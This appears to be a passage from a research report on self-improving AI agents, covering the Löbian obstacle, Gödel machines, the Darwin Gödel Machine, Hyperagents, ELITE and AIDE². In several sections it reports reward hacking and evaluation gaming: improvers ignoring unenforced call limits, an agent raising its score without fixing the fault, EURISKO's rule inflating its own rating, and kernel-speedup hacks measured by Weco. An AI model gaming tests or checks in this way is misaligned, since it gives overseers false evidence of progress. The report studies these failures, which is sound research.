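The fourth agent may be much faster than the first and better at finding proofs, and it still has ordinary set theory, which is enough for most of mathematics. But it has used up the extra axioms that allowed its predecessors to approve successors. Starting with more of these axioms only postpones the problem. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent that starts with *T*₇ and can justify only seven rewrites.

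The argument applies whether B is a separate machine or A's own next version. Self-modification is the special case in which the successor replaces its predecessor. Steunebrink similarly describes changes to a copy as a generalisation of changes to a running program in MIRI's interview. Fallenstein and Soares treat even inaction as self-modification, with the agent rewriting itself into an identical one.

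This last idea is a problem for the Gödel machine, because its target theorem compares a rewrite with leaving the software alone. Leaving it alone also produces a future Gödel machine, whose theory the present machine can't prove consistent. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so the future machine might happen to "prove" that it should adopt the best possible policy. The present machine can't rule this out, so Fallenstein and Soares conclude that it can't prove any action strictly better than leaving its software alone.

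That conclusion seems too broad. In the lever example, pressing the lever now earns the maximum reward, and no later machine could make up for the reward lost by waiting. The objection works better against Schmidhuber's example of a faster proof searcher. Finding proofs sooner is useful only if they lead to good rewrites, and the machine can't assume they will.

### The opposite danger

Fallenstein and Soares show that an agent can go wrong if it simply accepts its own theory as reliable. In their example, called the procrastination paradox, an agent has to make sure that someone presses a button, but it doesn't matter when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits it will face the same choice again with the same code.

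The agent reasons that if it waits, at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later. If it trusts its future proofs, it concludes that the button will get pressed in either case, so it waits. It reasons the same way at every later step and never presses the button.

An agent using ordinary set theory can't justify waiting in this way, so it presses the button. The Löbian obstacle blocks many good successors, but here it prevents a bad decision. A fix for the obstacle has to let the agent trust its successor without letting it put off its task forever.

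### Repairs that keep proof

The tiling paper has better constructions than the four-generation chain. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, two of them allow an endless series of agents in which each can justify activating the next and no agent's ability to prove things falls below a fixed level. In 2014, Fallenstein and Soares still considered a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

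Benja Fallenstein found another endless series by limiting the kinds of statements on which each agent trusts its successor. Fallenstein and Soares number the theories upwards, so that an agent using *T*₁ can trust a successor using *T*₂, which can trust one using *T*₃, and so on without end. The trust covers only statements that something holds at every time, where a computer could check any single time. In a computable environment, one example is "The AI does not destroy the world up to time *t*", for every *t*. Many safety conditions have this form, and comparisons of total reward can have it too if rewards are computable and count for less the further off they are. For other statements, the agent still has no general reason to trust its successor.

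Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar brought some of this work into HOL, a formal logic used in proof-checking software. Their 2015 paper applies model polymorphism, a technique meant for checking systems that replace themselves. The technique needs extra axioms that can't be proved in HOL, about the existence of very large infinite sets. The paper is one of three covered in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016).

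A more drastic option is to change the rules of reasoning. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces Löb's theorem to three common assumptions: that an agent knows the consequences of what it knows, that it knows that it knows them, and that it knows whatever its logic proves. Several standard logics of knowledge and belief, used in game theory, philosophy and computer science to model agents, become inconsistent once agents can form sentences that refer to themselves. The paper offers two replacements that avoid the obstacle and still give a defensible account of human-like knowledge, but an agent using them must give up some familiar rules.

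### Reasoning with probabilities

Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that a proof about the outside world is no more reliable than a statistical calculation, because it starts from assumed probabilities for what the world is like. Hibbard accepts that agents can prove things in pure mathematics without such assumptions. This leaves a role for proof in checking a successor's code, where Fallenstein and Soares expect self-improving systems to use it. For example, an agent could prove that two programs always give the same output without assuming anything about the weather, but it would need such assumptions to prove that a robot will be safe outdoors.

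Using probabilities might also avoid the Löbian obstacle, since an agent could be highly confident in its successor without proving it reliable. In 2013, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* introduced an early attempt, a method by Paul Christiano that lets a system assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. But Fallenstein and Soares report that the procrastination paradox returns in almost the same form, and no real computer could run the method.

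Logical induction, a later approach, is computable in principle. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them, and improves those probabilities over time. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) shows that it also learns what its own probabilities are, to within a shrinking margin of error. Some sentences are true exactly when the inductor gives them a probability below 50%. Confidence either way would make the inductor wrong, and its probabilities for such sentences settle close to 50%. These guarantees hold only in the long run, and the inductor's early probabilities can be almost arbitrary.

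*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) proves tiling results for agents that choose whatever has the highest expected utility. The easiest result is for an agent that picks its entire plan at once. If outcomes depend only on behaviour, then for any plan that includes self-modification, there is an equally good plan that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But because this agent makes all its decisions at the start, it never has to trust a later one.

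Their more realistic theorem covers an agent that makes each decision when it comes up. The agent knows what method it will use later, but not what it will choose. But the theorem needs strong assumptions. The agent must value its future choice at least as highly as it would if it already knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. The theorem also assumes that each self-modification can change the agent's response to only one observation and can't force another self-modification.

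This last restriction rules out the chains of changes that make up recursive self-improvement. The conclusion also differs from what a Gödel machine requires, since an agent that never prefers to modify itself will keep its safeguards but has no reason to improve its code. Demski and colleagues hope to use logical induction to relax the assumptions, though they expect even those results to be "woefully unrealistic".

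### Statistical evidence instead of proof

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) keeps Schmidhuber's strict acceptance test but replaces the proof with statistical evidence of improvement. The user sets a limit on the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement, and the system divides that allowance among its tests. With a limit of 5%, for example, the first test might get 2.5%, the second 1.25%, and so on, halving each time, so the total stays below 5% however many tests there are. The tenth test would get only about 0.005%, so a change would need much stronger evidence to pass it. The system may then miss real improvements or need much more testing to confirm them.

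This avoids the Löbian obstacle because the system measures how well a new version performs and doesn't have to prove that its reasoning is sound. But the guarantee covers only the measured objective. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which uses benchmark scores as its acceptance test, has the same limitation. Moser and colleagues prove by construction that every update in a series can raise the score on a limited test while lowering the system's true performance.

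## The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents: coding agents that edit themselves

Language models can suggest useful changes to a program but can rarely prove that a change will help. Since 2023, several research groups have built self-editing systems that drop the Gödel machine's proof requirement and test changes instead. All of these systems edit the harness around the model and leave the model itself unchanged.

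### STOP: an improver applied to itself

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch et al., 2023) starts with a short program called the seed improver. Given another program and a way to score it, the seed improver prompts a language model for several better versions and returns the one with the highest score. Because the seed improver is also a program, it can work on its own code. Its score is the average quality of the solutions it produces on a set of practice problems. In each round, the current improver generates rewrites of itself, and the best one runs the next round.

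In the main practice problem, a hidden rule labels each string of ten bits according to whether certain bits add up to an odd or even number. Some of the labels are wrong, and the solution has to predict the labels of new strings. The average score on fresh puzzles rose over the first three rounds with GPT-4 as the model, but fell with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, two weaker models.

GPT-3.5 started slightly ahead of GPT-4, at 65% to 61%, but only 3 of its 25 runs gained 3% or more. It often had a reasonable idea, such as a genetic algorithm, but implemented it badly. Some of its edits did little harm to a short puzzle solution but broke the longer improver. Mixtral declined more slowly because most of its changes were harmless, such as better documentation.

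Zelikman and colleagues also tested a GPT-4 improver from the fourth round on five kinds of problem not used in its development. It beat the seed improver on all five. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on 3-SAT, a logic problem, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on an assignment problem. The rewritten program was better at improving other programs, though that doesn't guarantee it was better at improving itself. They say that STOP is "not full recursive self-improvement", because the language model never changes.

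The loop also favoured improvers that ignored the limits on calls to the model when nothing enforced those limits, because ignoring them led to higher scores. An early version of the scoring code reported an accuracy of over 1,000% when a rewritten improver returned its predictions in an unexpected format.

### The cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

STOP kept only one improver at a time, so a bad rewrite could spoil every later round. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a system that stores every working version in an archive and can return to any of them.

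The archive starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a frozen model and two tools. One tool runs commands, and the other can view a whole file or overwrite it. Each of the system's 80 iterations then adds a new agent, as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few working children.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed. It writes a description of one general improvement, in the style of a request to a software engineer.
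3. The parent makes that change to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents on the harder benchmark go on to 200.
5. Any child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, whatever its score.

This acceptance test is far looser than Schmidhuber's. A low score doesn't remove an agent, but it reduces the agent's chance of becoming a parent. For an agent that solves a fraction *a* of its tasks and has *n* working children, the chance is proportional to

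*w* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5, which falls to 0.1 once it has four working children. An agent that solves 20% and has no children has a weight of about 0.05, so the system picks it about half as often as the stronger agent with four children.

This tolerance helped in the main run. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, so a rule that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded them.

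### How much the self-editing added

Zhang and colleagues tested the Darwin Gödel Machine on two benchmarks. SWE-bench tests whether an agent can fix problems that users reported in open-source Python projects, and Polyglot consists of programming exercises in several languages. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, the system raised its SWE-bench score from 20.0% to 50.0%. With o3-mini solving the exercises, its score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000.

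The edits were sensible software engineering. The system changed the file tool so that an agent could view selected lines and replace a short passage without rewriting the whole file. It also made agents attempt a task several times and use a model to choose the best attempt.

To find out what produced the gains, Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the system and ran it again. The Polyglot scores here come from the 50 exercises used during the runs:

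| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Highest scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive; latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

With the improver fixed, so that the starting agent made every edit, the system still gained 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 for the full system. More than half of the improvement therefore didn't require a better improver. The remaining 11 and 10 points are evidence that the edited agents had become better at editing. Further evidence is that 51.3% of the full system's child agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the improver was fixed.

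This evidence has limits. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot, where it averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but they give no such figures for SWE-bench or for the reduced versions. Running the full system on SWE-bench also cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for the version with a fixed editor, so some of its advantage may come from the extra spending.

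Removing the archive reduced performance the most. Each agent then had to build on the one before it, so a poor edit made the next improvement harder to find.

Scores could also have risen because the agents were learning the benchmark. The o1 model had access to the hidden tests for each failed SWE-bench task when it suggested an improvement. Zhang and colleagues inspected the edits and found no hard-coded answers, but in a separate experiment a self-edited agent raised its score without fixing the fault it was supposed to fix. The edited SWE-bench harness also outperformed the starting one with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model not used during the run, solving 59.5% of the tasks instead of 19.0%.

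### Why coding is a special case

A coding agent is tested on the same skills it uses to edit itself, which is not true of agents in most fields. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent tested on poetry, which could learn to write better poems without getting any better at editing its own code. The skills also overlap in AI research, the field of AIDE², a research agent that rewrites research agents.

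Even in coding, the match is imperfect. In the Polyglot experiment, o3-mini solved the exercises but Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the edits. The final harness more than doubled o3-mini's score on the full benchmark but raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's only from 32.0% to 33.3%, so by that measure it did little for the model making the edits. Zhang and colleagues present these results as evidence that the improvements generalise across models, but a gain of 1.3 percentage points seems weak support for that claim.

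An agent can also be good at coding tasks and still produce weak descendants. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025) describes a system that judges each agent by the combined benchmark scores of its descendants. This comes closer to measuring how well an agent improves other agents, although the descendants are still scored on coding tasks. On SWE-bench and Polyglot, the system outperformed earlier self-improving coding agents in less time.

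The Darwin Gödel Machine also uses a fixed procedure to choose its edits. The agent carries out each edit, but o1 first generates a proposal for it, following instructions that people wrote for coding agents. The system can't change those instructions, even if they suit a new task badly.

### Hyperagents: an editor that can edit itself

*Hyperagents*, which appeared in March 2026 and was revised that November, removes this restriction. A hyperagent is a single program with a task part that does the job and an editing part that can rewrite both the task part and itself. Jenny Zhang led both projects.

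The starting program is very simple. Its editing part receives the results of earlier agents, the number of iterations left, and a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code. No separate model decides what needs fixing. The rest of the cycle works much as before, and the system still picks parents from an archive of past versions.

This freedom brought no clear advantage in coding. The new system improved from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, while the Darwin Gödel Machine had improved from 14.2% to 30.7%. That fits the argument about overlapping skills, since a separate editor should matter least in coding.

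Zhang and colleagues then tried two tasks outside ordinary software work. In the first, an agent read a research paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it. In the second, it wrote a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements while the robot learns. Agents practised on rewards for walking forward, but the final test was to make the robot raise its body as high as possible. These are the median scores from five runs of 100 iterations, all on tasks that the agents had not seen:

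| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Starting editor makes every edit | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, with instructions adapted by people | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The starting agent could form an opinion about a paper, but it scored zero on paper decisions because it didn't give its answers in the required format. Part of the rise to 0.710 therefore came from learning to use that format.

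Hyperagents clearly beat the original Darwin Gödel Machine on both tasks, but their lead over the version that people had adapted was not statistically significant. The main benefit was that the system made for itself roughly the adaptations that people had previously made by hand.

Some of the changes to the editing part resemble what a careful engineer would add. One hyperagent wrote code to track scores across generations and see which edits had led to lasting gains. Another change added a memory file, which can help later edits avoid repeating mistakes. According to its notes, generation 55 judged papers with 63% accuracy but was too harsh, while generation 66 overcorrected, accepting 94% of papers, and its accuracy fell to 52%. The next edit set stricter criteria for acceptance.

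### The test on Olympiad mathematics

To test whether the editing part had improved, Zhang and colleagues froze it and gave it 50 iterations to produce better agents for an unfamiliar task. They used a separate set of problems to choose the best agent it produced, then subtracted the starting agent's test score from the chosen agent's. They called the difference "improvement@50", or imp@50. If the starting agent scores 0.10 and the chosen agent scores 0.45, imp@50 is 0.35.

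The new task was to grade solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. An agent had to label each solution incorrect, partial, almost correct or correct, and its score was the share of labels that matched those of human experts.

From each of the five earlier runs on papers and robots, Zhang and colleagues took one hyperagent whose descendants had improved a lot within a few generations. They all began at about zero on the mathematics task, and with their editing parts frozen, they had a median imp@50 of 0.630. The initial agent, given the same 50 iterations, had a median of 0.0. Agents from the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine also had a median of 0.0, even though they had done well on papers and robots.

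A transferred hyperagent brings along its old task part too, which might contain something useful for grading. The researchers therefore transferred each part separately:

| What they transferred | Median imp@50 | Range over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.13 |
| Task part only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.56 |
| Editing part only | 0.620 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Both parts | 0.630 | 0.54 to 0.63 |

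Almost all of the benefit came from the editing part. This is strong evidence of a meta-level improvement, because the old and new editors worked on the same unfamiliar problem and the new one did much better. The result also nearly meets one of the requirements in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, that a revised improver should beat its predecessor on failures that are new to both.

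The size of the gain is harder to interpret. As with the papers, the starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. Choosing among the four labels at random would score 0.25 on average, so an editor could gain that much by fixing the format alone. The rest of the gain required some grading ability, but the frozen model may already have had much of that ability. ProofAutoGrader, a human-designed grader for this benchmark, scored 0.670 on the same test.

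Still, fixing the format was evidently not easy for the initial editor, which gained 0.01 or less over 50 iterations in four of its five runs.

The two editors may also have used different amounts of compute. Each iteration is one chance to create a new agent, but an edited hyperagent can call the model more often within an iteration, up to a time limit. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future work compare systems using equal compute. Until someone does that, it is unclear how much of the new editor's advantage comes from better decisions and how much from using more compute.

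### Whether the gains compound

A better editor should be able to build a still better one. To test this, Zhang and colleagues reran the mathematics task for 200 iterations, this time letting the editing part keep changing. They compared runs that started from transferred hyperagents with runs that started from scratch.

The transferred hyperagents improved faster early on, but their lead had almost disappeared by the end. Their median score was 0.640, against 0.610 for the runs from scratch, and the difference was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues point out that improvements become harder at higher scores, so a small lead could still be meaningful, but five runs of each kind are too few to distinguish such a lead from chance.

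Another run combined a transferred editing part with ProofAutoGrader. After 200 iterations, the score had risen from 0.670 to 0.700, and from 0.561 to 0.601 on the full benchmark. The system could therefore improve on a good human design, but this gain in grading doesn't show that the editor was improving faster and faster.

Zhang and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". The editor had improved, but they report that progress still levelled off within a few hundred iterations, perhaps because the tasks and the scoring never changed.

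### Choosing changes without benchmark scores

Testing every new agent on a benchmark is slow and expensive, and it may also teach the agents the benchmark's quirks. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, tried leaving the benchmark out of the loop. Schmidhuber is one of the paper's authors. Their system, ELITE, improves an agent in five steps:

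1. A model reads the agent's code and proposes seven changes, each aimed at a particular weakness.
2. It makes each change in a separate copy of the agent.
3. Fixed scripts discard any copy that doesn't run or lacks something an agent needs.
4. The model compares the remaining copies. It works out which changes fit together, which overlap and which conflict, then writes a compatible set into the original agent.
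5. If the combined version passes a stricter set of checks, including a short trial of its main functions, it becomes the next parent. Otherwise the old agent stays.

In one case, a copy had gained the ability to read all of a command's output, and another could report whether the command had succeeded. ELITE combined the two without a benchmark score for either copy.

Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine. All three started from the same harness and used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese model. The two older systems used 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench, to guide their changes. The researchers then tested the finished agents on those same 60 tasks, and on samples from two benchmarks that none of the systems had used. The results are averages of three runs:

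| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | $8 |

ELITE nearly matched the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine on the tasks they had practised on, and it did better on the unfamiliar benchmarks. The two older systems had gained more than 26 points on SWE-bench Pro, but almost none of that gain carried over to the unfamiliar benchmarks. This suggests that much of what they learned was specific to the 60 practice tasks. An ELITE run also took about 5 hours, compared with 43 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 16 for the Huxley-Gödel Machine.

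With another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, leaving out the scores hurt performance more on SWE-bench Pro, where ELITE reached 45.6% and the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 50.0%. ELITE again did better on the other two benchmarks, although the older systems had only one run each.

In one DeepSeek run, ELITE accepted five new agents over ten generations, and most of the gain came from the first. It raised the SWE-bench Pro score from 60.0% to 81.7%. The other four together added 5 points, and the score fell twice along the way. The researchers measured these scores after the run, so the scores did not influence it.

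Of the seven copies behind that first big gain, six scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, and the seventh scored 3.3%. Nearly any reasonable edit would have fixed much of what was wrong with the starting harness, so avoiding the disastrous edit mattered more than finding the best one. This helps explain why ELITE can work without scores but needs its basic checks. When Ren and colleagues removed the checks, the average SWE-bench Pro score was 59.4%, slightly worse than the starting agent's.

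Gains came more slowly with a better starting harness. When ELITE started with mini-swe-agent, an established coding agent, and used Claude Opus 5.5, its score rose from 71.7% to 73.3% with the first accepted change, 80.0% with the third and 83.3% with the sixth.

None of this settles whether ELITE's agents became better at improving themselves. Ren and colleagues tested seven variants, but none kept the starting agent as the editor throughout. Comparing ELITE with such a variant would have distinguished improved editing ability from an accumulation of useful edits, as a similar comparison did for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

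### What stayed fixed

The underlying model stayed the same during every run, so a new harness could only help it use the abilities it already had. STOP's results suggest how much those abilities matter, since the same method improved with GPT-4 and deteriorated with GPT-3.5. Zhang and colleagues imagine a future Darwin Gödel Machine that rewrites its own training code and produces a new model, but left this out because of the cost and complexity.

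The tests also stayed fixed. Hyperagents could rewrite their prompts, tools, memory and editing methods, but not the evaluator or the task data. Zhang and colleagues kept these two unchanged for safety, to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation, and to keep the runs comparable. ELITE had no benchmark in its loop, but it couldn't change the scripts that checked whether a new agent was valid.

The rule for choosing parents was usually fixed as well. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues let hyperagents rewrite it, starting from random choice. Every run soon arrived at a version of a known method that balances high-scoring agents against those with few children. With the rewritten rules, the average score on the paper and robot tasks was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the human-written rule. With five runs of each, none of these differences was statistically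 significant.

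## AIDE²: a research agent that rewrites research agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests its agents on fixing software, which is only a rough guide to whether they can improve AI. AIDE², a system from Weco AI, tests its agents on AI research. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) first had a human-built research agent rewrite a simpler one for eight days. They then used one of the rewritten agents to do the rewriting, to see whether it did better than the human-built agent.

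### Two loops and a hidden score

In the inner loop, a research agent receives working code, such as a program that trains a predictive model, and a way to score that code. The agent tries one change after another, sees a score for each, and stops when it has spent a fixed dollar budget on language model calls and running its code. It then submits the version it picks as best.

The outer loop treats that agent's own code as the thing to improve:

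1. A second agent, the outer agent, reads the earlier inner agents and their grades, then rewrites the best one so far.
2. The new agent works through a fixed set of tasks, with the same budget that every other agent had.
3. AIDE² scores the solutions on data that the new agent never saw. The average over all tasks is the agent's grade.
4. If the grade beats the previous best, the new agent becomes the one to rewrite next. If not, AIDE² rejects it.

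The tasks come from machine learning, from programming-contest puzzles with no perfect answer, and from the design of harnesses for other AI systems.

The inner agent works towards a public score but is graded on a private one. If it tunes a prediction model to fit the quirks of the public data, the public score goes up but the private score doesn't. If AIDE² selected agents by the public score, it would favour those best at finding quirks. This danger was real, because about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the best agent so far on the public score. EURISKO had no such safeguard, so its rule H59 could raise its own rating directly.

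The barrier has two gaps. The outer agent sees the private grades, so over many attempts it could fit its rewrites to this set of tasks. The inner agent's code could also affect the grading. One task's private scoring script crashed on every test case if a single case failed, and the final agent included a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that AIDE² repaired the fault when it might have exploited it, but the patch could still have raised the agent's grade without making it better at research.

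### Eight days of rewriting

The starting agent, AIDE₀, was a stripped-down version of an earlier Weco agent. It drafted solutions, fixed their bugs, and kept refining whichever had the highest score. For comparison, Weco used its production agent, which its staff had developed over two years.

AIDE² made 99 rewrites in eight days and accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the human-built agent's 0.749. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

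These counts are weaker evidence than they look, because grades are noisy and a useless rewrite will sometimes set a record by luck. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) calculate that if grading errors are independent, a run of 99 rewrites with no real effect would produce 4.2 acceptances on average, and about one such run in nine would produce seven or more.

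The timing of the acceptances is better evidence. Lucky records come mostly at the start, while the record is still easy to beat. Luck alone would give only about 1.5 acceptances after step 20, and the main run had five. But the two further runs had no more acceptances in total than luck would often produce, and Weco tested only agents from the main run on other benchmarks.

The final agent, AIDE₈₅, takes its name from the step at which AIDE² accepted it. Its main changes would be familiar to anyone who builds such agents:

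- AIDE₀ usually stuck with its first promising solution. AIDE₈₅ divides its effort among five strategies, such as cautious edits or an aggressive rewrite, and favours those that have done well. Every five steps it also takes the best solution so far and continues it under a different strategy.
- AIDE₀ put the full history of its attempts into most prompts, which grew until some runs exceeded the model's limit and crashed. AIDE₈₅ uses a short summary. If at least 15% of its attempts have bugs, it adds up to three recent error messages.
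- AIDE₈₅ reminds the model in every request for code that a private test will follow, and that it should prefer solutions that generalise.

By the end of a run, the prompts were typically 7 to 50 times smaller than AIDE₀'s, depending on the benchmark. Because the budget is fixed, the shorter prompts could leave room for more attempts. In the rest of the code, a rule meant to avoid solutions with suspiciously high scores never changed which solution the agent chose, and Srikanth and colleagues can't say which of the remaining parts produce the gains.

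### Results on other benchmarks

Weco tested four agents on benchmarks that had played no part in selection. ALE-Bench has programming-contest puzzles, MLE-Bench has machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench has research codebases to improve. The WeatherBench 2 task was to improve the core of a physics-based forecasting program, which was unlike anything in the selection tasks. The figures after ± are standard errors:

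| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE₀ (start) | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| AIDE₄₇ | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| AIDE₈₅ (final) | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Human-built | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final agent beat the starting agent on all four, so the rewriting produced real improvements. AIDE₄₇ scored slightly higher than AIDE₈₅ on MLE-Bench and WeatherBench 2, but within the margin of error. The two rewrites that AIDE² accepted after step 47 brought a clear gain only on ALE-Bench.

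The comparison with two years of human work is less clear-cut. On FML-Bench, the final agent and the human-built one scored about the same. The final agent has a large lead on ALE-Bench, but the human-built agent was a weak baseline there, doing no better than AIDE₀. WeatherBench 2 was a single task with three attempts per agent. AIDE₄₇ and AIDE₈₅ found much the same successful change in all three attempts, while AIDE₀ and the human-built agent each came close to it at most once.

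AIDE₈₅'s advantage also carried over to other models, though not evenly. With $20 per attempt on ALE-Bench, AIDE₈₅ scored 1858 running on Gemini 3 Flash, a small Google model, while AIDE₀ scored 1796 running on Anthropic's much stronger Claude Fable 5. AIDE₀ did worse partly because 48 of its runs at this budget exceeded the model's limit and ended early. On MLE-Bench, switching from AIDE₀ to AIDE₈₅ made no clear difference to Fable 5's performance.

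Every agent had the same budget on each benchmark, but that budget excludes the eight-day search. Whether such searches are worth the resources they use is disputed. *Dalek* (2026), a paper on the design of AI agents, reports that in earlier work automatic harness rewriting did not consistently beat letting a model use more compute on each task when both had the same budget.

### Less reward hacking

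Weco also measured reward hacking on a kind of task that AIDE² had not used for selection. The agents had to speed up kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on graphics chips. While working, an agent saw only how fast its kernel ran in isolation. Weco then inserted the kernel into the training of a real model. It counted an apparent speedup as reward hacking if less than half of it remained during training, or if the kernel crashed.

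AIDE₀ did this in 21 of 38 cases (55%), AIDE₄₇ and the human-built agent in 15 each (39%), and AIDE₈₅ in 12 (32%). The three-case difference between AIDE₈₅ and the human-built agent is too small to show that AIDE₈₅ is more honest, but the fall from 21 to 12 is more substantial. In its first account of the experiment, in July 2026, Weco reported a fall from 63% to 34%, according to *AIDE²* (2026), an article by the Tunisian AI consultancy Noqta.

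Selecting on private scores probably helped, because a rewrite that encouraged shortcuts would tend to score worse. The reminder about private tests may have helped too. Weco didn't test whether removing either one would raise the rate again.

### The outer agent never changed

The human-built agent did all the rewriting in the main run. It edited the code of AIDE₄₇ and AIDE₈₅, but neither helped edit the next version. The outer agent used Claude Opus 4.7 throughout, and the inner agents used Gemini 3 Flash. All seven gains therefore came from the same improver, which did not get better between the first day and the eighth.

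Srikanth and colleagues nevertheless call the main run recursive self-improvement, because each accepted agent becomes the starting point for the next rewrite. By this report's definition, it is repeated improvement by a fixed improver, like the model that kept revising programs for a simulated robot. Their description has some merit, since the inner and outer agents share a basic design and do similar work, so a better inner agent might also make a better outer one. But Noqta reports that Weco's own scale treats that as a separate achievement, placing the main run at Level 1, "Net Positive", and reserving Level 2, "Ignition", for an improved agent that is also a better improver.

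### Putting a discovered agent in charge

Srikanth and colleagues gave AIDE₄₇ the outer role in what they call the ignition test. It made 50 rewrites in each of three runs, and the human-built agent did the same in three more. The first agent rewritten in all six runs was a copy of AIDE₄₇.

The identical start matters because, as with ELITE, a crude agent is easier to improve than a polished one. Chen and colleagues examined 26 studies that claimed a better improver and found only four that compared an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points on equal budgets. In one of the four, MetaRSI, the two improvers worked on copies of the same system, and the updated one added 7.2 points while the original added 4.9. The newer editor also did better in Hyperagents' transfer test, though on a grading task and not on AI research.

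Weco's test ended in a draw. AIDE₄₇ kept finding rewrites that raised the grade, and its three runs ended at an average of 0.780, compared with 0.782 for the human-built agent. AIDE₄₇ got close to its final level in about 20 steps and the human-built agent in about 40, so AIDE₄₇ may have been twice as fast. But with only three runs each, one lucky early rewrite could also account for much of that difference. Srikanth and colleagues call the test inconclusive and claim only that AIDE₄₇ was not obviously worse in the role.

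The test also didn't try AIDE₀, the agent AIDE₄₇ descends from, in the outer role, so we can't tell whether the rewriting made AIDE₄₇ better at improving other agents. AIDE₄₇ roughly matched Weco's human-built production agent in that role, which could mean either that the rewriting turned a poor improver into a much better one or that AIDE₀ would have done equally well.

### Why three runs were too few

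An inner agent may find a good solution on one attempt and miss it on the next, so its grade varies even when its code doesn't. If a useless rewrite gets a lucky grade, the outer loop bases later rewrites on it, and the inflated grade makes a real improvement harder to recognise. Two runs with the same outer agent can therefore produce very different results. The final grades are also the highest of many noisy ones, so a proper comparison would test the final agents again on fresh tasks. Srikanth and colleagues considered repeating the runs and retesting the agents too expensive.

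They don't estimate how many runs would be enough, but the standard calculation for comparing two averages gives an idea. The answer depends on how large the true difference between the improvers is, relative to the spread (the standard deviation) among runs with the same improver. The table assumes that the experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The main run's pace implies about four days for 50 steps, and the last column adds up the time for all the runs:

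| True difference | Runs per improver | Total running time |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 times the spread | 3 | 24 days |
| Twice the spread | 6 | 48 days |
| Equal to the spread | 17 | 136 days |
| Half the spread | 64 | 512 days |

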